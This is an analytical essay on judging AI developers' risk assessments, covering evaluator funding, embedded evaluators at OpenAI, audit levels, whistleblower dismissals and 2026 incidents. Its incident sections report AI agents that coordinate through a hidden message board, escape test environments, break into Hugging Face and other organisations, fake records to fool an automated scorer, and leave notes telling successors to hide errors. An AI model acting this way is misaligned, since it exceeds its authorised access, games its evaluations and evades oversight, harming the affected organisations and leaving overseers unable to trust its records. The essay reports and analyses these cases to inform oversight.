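The best-known dispute about funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. It accepted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributing mathematicians about the funding.

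When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power, another version of the model and a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap does not prove that it cheated. OpenAI's funding of the test also did not stop Epoch from publishing the lower score. But people who read about FrontierMath in November 2024 could not take the funding into account. FrontierMath measured a skill, so developers want high scores on it. A developer that paid for a test of dangerous abilities would want a low score, and could get one by funding a test that was too hard or by not trying to draw out the model's full ability.

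Evaluators can refuse developers' money, but they still need funding. Many people who donate to AI safety organisations already worry about AI, and they would presumably give less if they came to think the danger was small. This gives the evaluators they fund some reason to find problems. A reassuring report from such an evaluator therefore goes against its own interest more than an alarming one does, which is a reason to give it more weight.

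### Working inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because developers use their models internally long before they sell them, and a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training in that time. Citing METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself, and outsiders can't test procedures by sending questions to a model.

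OpenAI's own findings give Apollo some support. While in training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026). Someone who saw only the finished model could easily have missed this. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published its argument, so it had something to gain, but readers can judge the argument without relying on Apollo's word.

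In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named its first four evaluators: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

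| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's methods of aligning and controlling them | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
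| Goodfire | Training runs, for faults and misalignment | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will see relevant code and data, study the model's recorded reasoning from training runs, and question intermediate versions of models. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, on training meant to prevent scheming, so it may be reviewing methods it helped develop. But their earlier joint work did produce unwelcome results, including that models in training can come to prioritize the grader's preferences over the user's instructions.

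*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, planned to start in early December. Transluce will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

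Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with them. This requirement could easily deter employees with the most serious concerns.

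OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he agreed that the arrangements fell short of what Altman had pledged.

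Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine also has a conflict of interest. But readers can check several of the restrictions it objects to in the evaluators' own announcements.

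The rules on publication matter at least as much as the rules on access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable. In return, Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

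These rights make silence easier to interpret. Once Apollo reports each refusal, OpenAI can no longer withhold things without anyone noticing.

Under its agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the company's most capable ones. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone other than OpenAI's managers would therefore learn of an alarming result, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act on it.

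### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Altman's promise. The point in its title applies even to an evaluator with all of an employee's privileges. Without a specific claim to test, an evaluator could spend months at a company and leave with little more than an impression of its staff.

Apollo's answer is to test four claims, which it set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It thinks a developer must be able to make all four before it can safely continue:

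- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' attempts to align and control it.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- People would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence can count against any of these claims, but it can't always confirm them. A single clear example would refute the third claim, but failing to find one proves much less. Suppose a model attempts subversion in 1 of every 10,000 responses. An evaluator who reads 1,000 random responses has less than a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. At 100 responses a day, this would take one person 300 working days, or Apollo's team of six 50 days, which is more than half of their stay. Reading records of long tasks would take even longer.

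Evaluators can have AI models do some of the reading, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but those models were often unreliable. The calculation also assumes evaluators choose the responses at random. If the developer chooses them, 30,000 harmless responses might show only that the developer knew which ones were harmless. An evaluator with modest access and the right to draw its own sample could therefore learn more than one who reads many records chosen by the company.

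Some tests may need less access. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to make test results more trustworthy. "Double-blind" presumably means that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's inner workings. This would have prevented OpenAI from seeing FrontierMath's problems in advance, which was one of the worries about that benchmark. The method would suit tests with fixed questions better than investigations in which each step depends on earlier findings.

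### Levels of assurance

Anyone told that outsiders have reviewed a model needs to know how much the reviewers could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the first, which the paper considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

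Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's new evaluators seem to fall between these levels. They will have access to private material that outsiders have seldom seen, but each has a narrow task and none will assess the whole company.

The level of outside review matters a good deal to a reader. In the earlier worked example, a "low" rating from a developer with a stake in the result reduced the reader's estimate of the danger from 20% to 15%. If that example's outsider with very little access agrees with the rating, and its errors are independent of the developer's, the estimate should fall to about 11%. Agreement from an outsider with deep access, as accurate as the example's independent assessor, would lower it to about 4%. If the outsider has only checked the reasoning in the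 developer's report, and the reader could already see that the reasoning was sound, the estimate should stay near 15%.

Higher levels have more drawbacks for the company. Charnock and colleagues, who want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish at least every three months, list several. Evaluators may come across trade secrets or uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and hosting them takes up staff time that could go to other safety work. Lawsuits are a real concern for OpenAI, which California sued at about the time the company announced its programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

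Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures protect the company but could also hinder evaluators, so the researchers want evaluators to keep editorial control and to say whether redactions affect their conclusions. They also want developers to explain any refusal of access.

The people who make these proposals have interests too. Staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and some of those organizations would gain work and influence if audits became standard. Stephen Casper co-wrote that paper, both papers led by Charnock, and the Belfer study, so the four are not independent support for more outside scrutiny, though other researchers could repeat the Belfer study's counts.

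### Paying for audits and requiring them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from the industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose a body to oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

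Large AI developers could all pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors. But someone would have to run the fund, set the fee for each evaluation, and resist pressure from the companies that pay into it. AI also has far fewer competent evaluators than Gujarat had audit firms, so random assignment might keep picking the same two or three. Even with a fund, a developer could still refuse to give the evaluator access to a model.

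Governments could require access, but existing rules do so only in part. Under the EU's code of practice, developers that sign the safety chapter should have qualified independent evaluators test their models and should give those evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its embedded evaluators as supporting its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which goes well beyond what the accord requires, and took the omission as a sign that the company might be retreating from the pledge.

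Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. From 2028, each developer must also "annually retain a third party" to carry out an independent audit. The developer will therefore choose its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform, and will presumably pay for the audit. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with that part of the law, so an auditor could find it fully compliant without deciding whether its "low" risk rating is correct.

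## What incidents and insiders have revealed

Readers can also check a developer's risk assessments against what its models later do. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents test whether the companies control their agents as well as they thought, and whether they report bad news. They don't prove that any company's rating of catastrophic risk was wrong, because none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

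| Incident | When the developer knew | How it came out | The developer's earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | It saw warning signs from late May and made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | It had designed its test environment to prevent uncontrolled internet access |
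| An OpenAI model got into a system at Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, in June | During a review after the July attack | OpenAI told the Australian government in September | On 28 July it said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's models broke into three companies, months before July | When it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July | On 24 July it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low" |
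| Google's incident | By September, when it confirmed the case | The press reported it first | – |

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from the Australian system, although OpenAI said the model had not reached any individual's medical records.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models escaped a test environment that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating was therefore based on an incomplete record of what its models had done. The company raised the rating to "low" in August.

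### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs were supposed to work alone, but they began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both behaviours in late May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

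On 27 June a security alert led staff to the notes again, this time during a test of hacking ability. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the software service on 26 June, and they kept using it until it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

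OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. But the staff who investigated the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier. Such a failure to get information to the people who need it was one of Feynman's two explanations for the gap between NASA's managers and its engineers.

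Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. How bad a mistake this was depends partly on how many similar alerts were false alarms, since a security team can't stop work for every alert.

Whether anyone was to blame hardly matters to a reader of risk assessments. An OpenAI executive could have sincerely said in June that the company's agents were staying inside their test environments, and would have been wrong.

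### How OpenAI's account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face, one day after it had linked its agents to the attack. The company called its findings preliminary. It said that the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions.

Later disclosures made the incident look worse. OpenAI first described the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It published details of the May and June warnings on 26 August. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI still described the hacking tests as taking place in "a secure environment".

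Some of the July statements were accurate but easy to misread. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had since deactivated. In August it added that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. The July statement was still accurate, because it covered only Hugging Face, but readers could easily have thought that the problem was confined to one deactivated prototype.

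OpenAI also said on 28 July that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. That statement covered only what it had found "to date", and it was still investigating. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. OpenAI stressed that a notice did not necessarily mean its agents had compromised the organisation's systems or seen private information.

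An investigation that starts from one known break-in is more likely to raise the count than lower it, so these corrections don't prove that OpenAI was trying to minimise the incident. For the same reason, readers should treat a developer's first account of an incident as a minimum.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records at its offices for six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents using the message board quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds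 and unethical.

They also corrected OpenAI's original explanation of the motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check the record for cheating.

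This motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on a system card, because developers base much of their evidence about a model on automated scores and records of what it did, and these agents were trying to corrupt both. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators saw were clearly interested in tampering with those records. In about 7% of the records, agents had made it look as if they had done something they had not. All the faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. But better fakes would have been harder to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

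OpenAI drew on this investigation for its own report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI had also set the period under investigation. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had proposed earlier. The investigators could not examine the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but the investigators' scope did not include testing that claim.

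OpenAI asked for the remaining question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own figures support this conclusion. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The finding is useful to developers, but it also does more than any other finding to make the attack look like an accident of testing.

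The investigation improved as OpenAI gave more access. It was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they substantially revised their report each time. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. To check that these were complete, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Outsiders can therefore sometimes test whether a developer has given them a fair sample, even when they can't search its systems.

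METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They needed the models because the records were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues said that it made many errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. They could not question the other model. According to the report, OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained that model.

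A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigations to go further, tracing misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's remedy would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

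### Former employees and their right to speak

Investigators can miss things that employees know. But employees have often had good reason to keep quiet.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the agreements. Until then, when a former employee stayed silent, outsiders could infer almost nothing about whether that person was worried.

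The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other methods had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

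Some former employees did speak openly. Miles Brundage, who later led the work on audit levels described above, left OpenAI in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that companies have more incentive to cut corners because it is hard to make believable promises about safety or check that others are keeping theirs. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025) cited former employees of leading developers who said their companies were putting new products ahead of research and safety checks.

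CNBC's report also contains an example that rests on OpenAI's own admission rather than a critic's word. In April 2025 the company released a model even though some of its expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". It later said this had been "the wrong call". The testers had noticed the problem, so the mistake was in how the company weighed their judgement.

California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. But it does not protect staff who give information to an outside evaluator such as METR.

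Public criticism has become more common too. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, a signatory who worked at OpenAI, guessed that 8–10% of all staff at those companies had signed. Signing a letter about the whole industry is safer than accusing one's own employer, so the letter does not show that employees felt free to make such accusations. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned in September and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

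### The October dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Both men told CNBC (2026) or wrote publicly that they thought the cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

 

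In posts quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and never said which communications with METR it objected to. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

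OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private.

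The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Korbak's job was to help METR understand the attack, and an employee doing that could break a confidentiality rule by answering a question too fully. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The dismissals look less reasonable if the rules were not as clear as OpenAI says, because the company would then have punished people for misjudging limits it had failed to explain.

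Some evidence favours OpenAI, which had evidently tolerated a good deal of criticism before the dismissals. Balesni had said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. Against the company, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to its record in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, and Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. But dismissed employees have reputations to defend, as the company does, and most of the outsiders who took sides knew no more than anyone else.

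METR presumably knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment. It may have promised confidentiality, and it needs OpenAI's permission for future work.

Whatever the true reason, the dismissals could make it harder for outsiders to learn about problems. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI announced METR as one of four embedded evaluators. Even so, an embedded evaluator will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to it.

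### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has also responded to bad news by halting some of its own work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it went further and paused training, tests and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

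The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are better evidence than a statement that safety matters, because they delayed the company and probably reduced its revenue. The shelved release also shows that a model can fail OpenAI's own tests, which makes a pass by another model somewhat more informative.

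But OpenAI became much more cautious once the attack was public. In June its staff let a suspicious test continue, and in July the company restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. It may have later stopped for longer because it had learned how serious the problem was, or because carrying on would have looked terrible. The September pause is stronger evidence that OpenAI was responding to the risk if the trigger was a new incident it had found itself. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret because businesses would not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons.

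### Which cases become public

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that helped draft a bill the two recommend. The bill would create licensed outside organisations to check AI companies. Their claim fits Anthropic's case well. Nobody had noticed the three break-ins, and the company might have been able to keep them quiet, so its disclosure is good evidence of candour.

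The claim fits OpenAI's case less well. Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping its role secret, so it deserves less credit for disclosing it. Google confirmed its incident only after the press had reported it.

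An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody reveals it. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and a company that searches its records carefully can look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer has had 10 incidents and finds 90% of them, while another has had 30 and finds 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first will report nine incidents and the second six.

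The bias also affects comparisons over time. Anthropic found its break-ins, and OpenAI found the Australian one, only after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look. The jump in reported incidents after July therefore partly reflects better searching, and the lack of reports in the spring was poor evidence that agents were behaving well.

Accounts from insiders have similar problems. The people who speak out are probably more worried than their colleagues, but confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal keep some worried people silent, which biases the sample in the other direction. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

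One well-documented case can refute a general claim, such as that a test environment is isolated, but it doesn't show how often such claims are false. To show that, developers would have to report every incident above an agreed level of seriousness, and say how many runs they had searched and how. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI has introduced a framework for publishing examples of misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised actions and attempts to evade oversight. The public will learn more than before, but if OpenAI picks the examples, readers still won't be able to work out how often such behaviour occurs.

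## When AI companies warn about their own products

AI companies also volunteer alarming information when no incident has forced them to. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to investors before it sells them shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

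People disagree about why a company would warn about its own product. Some give the warning extra weight because it seems to go against the company's interests. Others think it is advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Still others suspect the company wants rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. If the company has either of these last two motives, its warning deserves little extra weight.

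### Danger as advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and promises of riches as two forms of the same hype. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argued similarly in September 2026 that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss and had helped set its products apart. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI also read as a "positioning statement".

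Ojha rejects this suspicion in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. She sees a man unusually close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming, and she admires how readily he concedes his opponents' points. But a skilled writer with something to sell might concede them too, so the tone of his essay can't show whether the suspicion is right.

A company's warning about its own product is easier to judge when outsiders can check the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it, and got a lot of publicity. It released the full model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic also got excellent publicity from withholding Mythos, but other companies could examine the bugs the model had found, so Anthropic's interest in publicity hardly mattered.

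Amodei has described safety as good for business, saying that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a company might profit from frightening people about AI in general while presenting itself as the careful supplier. Anthropic's public position fits this pattern, since the company describes future AI as possibly fatal and rates the misalignment risk from its current models as "low". These statements are consistent because they concern different systems, but Amodei's alarm about future AI doesn't prove that his company would be frank about the model it sells today.

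Some of what Anthropic's staff say is harder to explain as marketing, because it undercuts the company's claim to be careful. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company because he feared that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

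Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, added that the more senior employees generally worry more. Senior employees presumably own more shares, so if owning a stake made people complacent, they should worry less. However, Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared AI, so its most senior people may have been more worried from the start. Marks was also giving his own impression, and his colleagues might have answered a survey differently.

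The Daily Wire pointed out that Coxon had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, until earlier in the year. That seems a weak reason to suspect a grudge, because he objected to a race across the whole industry, and Hubinger, who agreed with him, still worked at Anthropic.

Warnings can also cost a company money. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Years of describing the danger will make it difficult for a company to argue in court that it didn't know about it.

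### Rules that would burden rivals

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written in its own favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was damaging start-ups.

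Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and which largely exempts smaller companies. Without such an exemption, the cost of complying with a rule usually takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but less than 0.02% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic had wanted to crush start-ups, it should have opposed the exemption. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier.

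A better version of Sacks's charge would concern large rivals. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic was already doing. Such a law costs Anthropic little and stops competitors from saving money by doing less, so Anthropic would gain from it even if it were also good for the public. Its support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence about its motives either way.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and licences tend to protect established companies. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and made it easier to hold developers responsible for catastrophes. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If he had warned about AI to get burdensome rules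 passed, he would presumably have kept supporting them. But OpenAI also warned of extinction and then fought a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, so it has not shown that it will give up much to prevent them.

Anthropic asked for a less strict version of SB 1047, and after the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company has thus tended to support moderate rules, which is roughly what one would expect from people who believe their own warnings and also run a business.

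Anthropic has also antagonized the government whose rules it would need to influence. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes lose customers over a principle. But it concerned what people do with AI, so it is weak evidence of how sincerely Amodei fears losing control of the technology.

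### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down. In a passage Moran quotes, he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The July letter from AI company employees, which more than 1,100 people signed, had a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

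Pacing is less drastic than it may sound. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word to mean controlling when developers build systems above a specified level of capability, and explains that the letter called for doing this internationally. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most signers want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and that they object to something much faster, such as AI systems rapidly building their own successors.

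The employees were therefore asking their companies to give up less than a general halt would require, and only if competitors did the same. Even so, it is hard to believe that 1,100 people at rival companies signed to advertise their employers' products. The letter is good evidence that many of them sincerely believe in the danger. They may be wrong, and some probably chose their employers because they were already worried.

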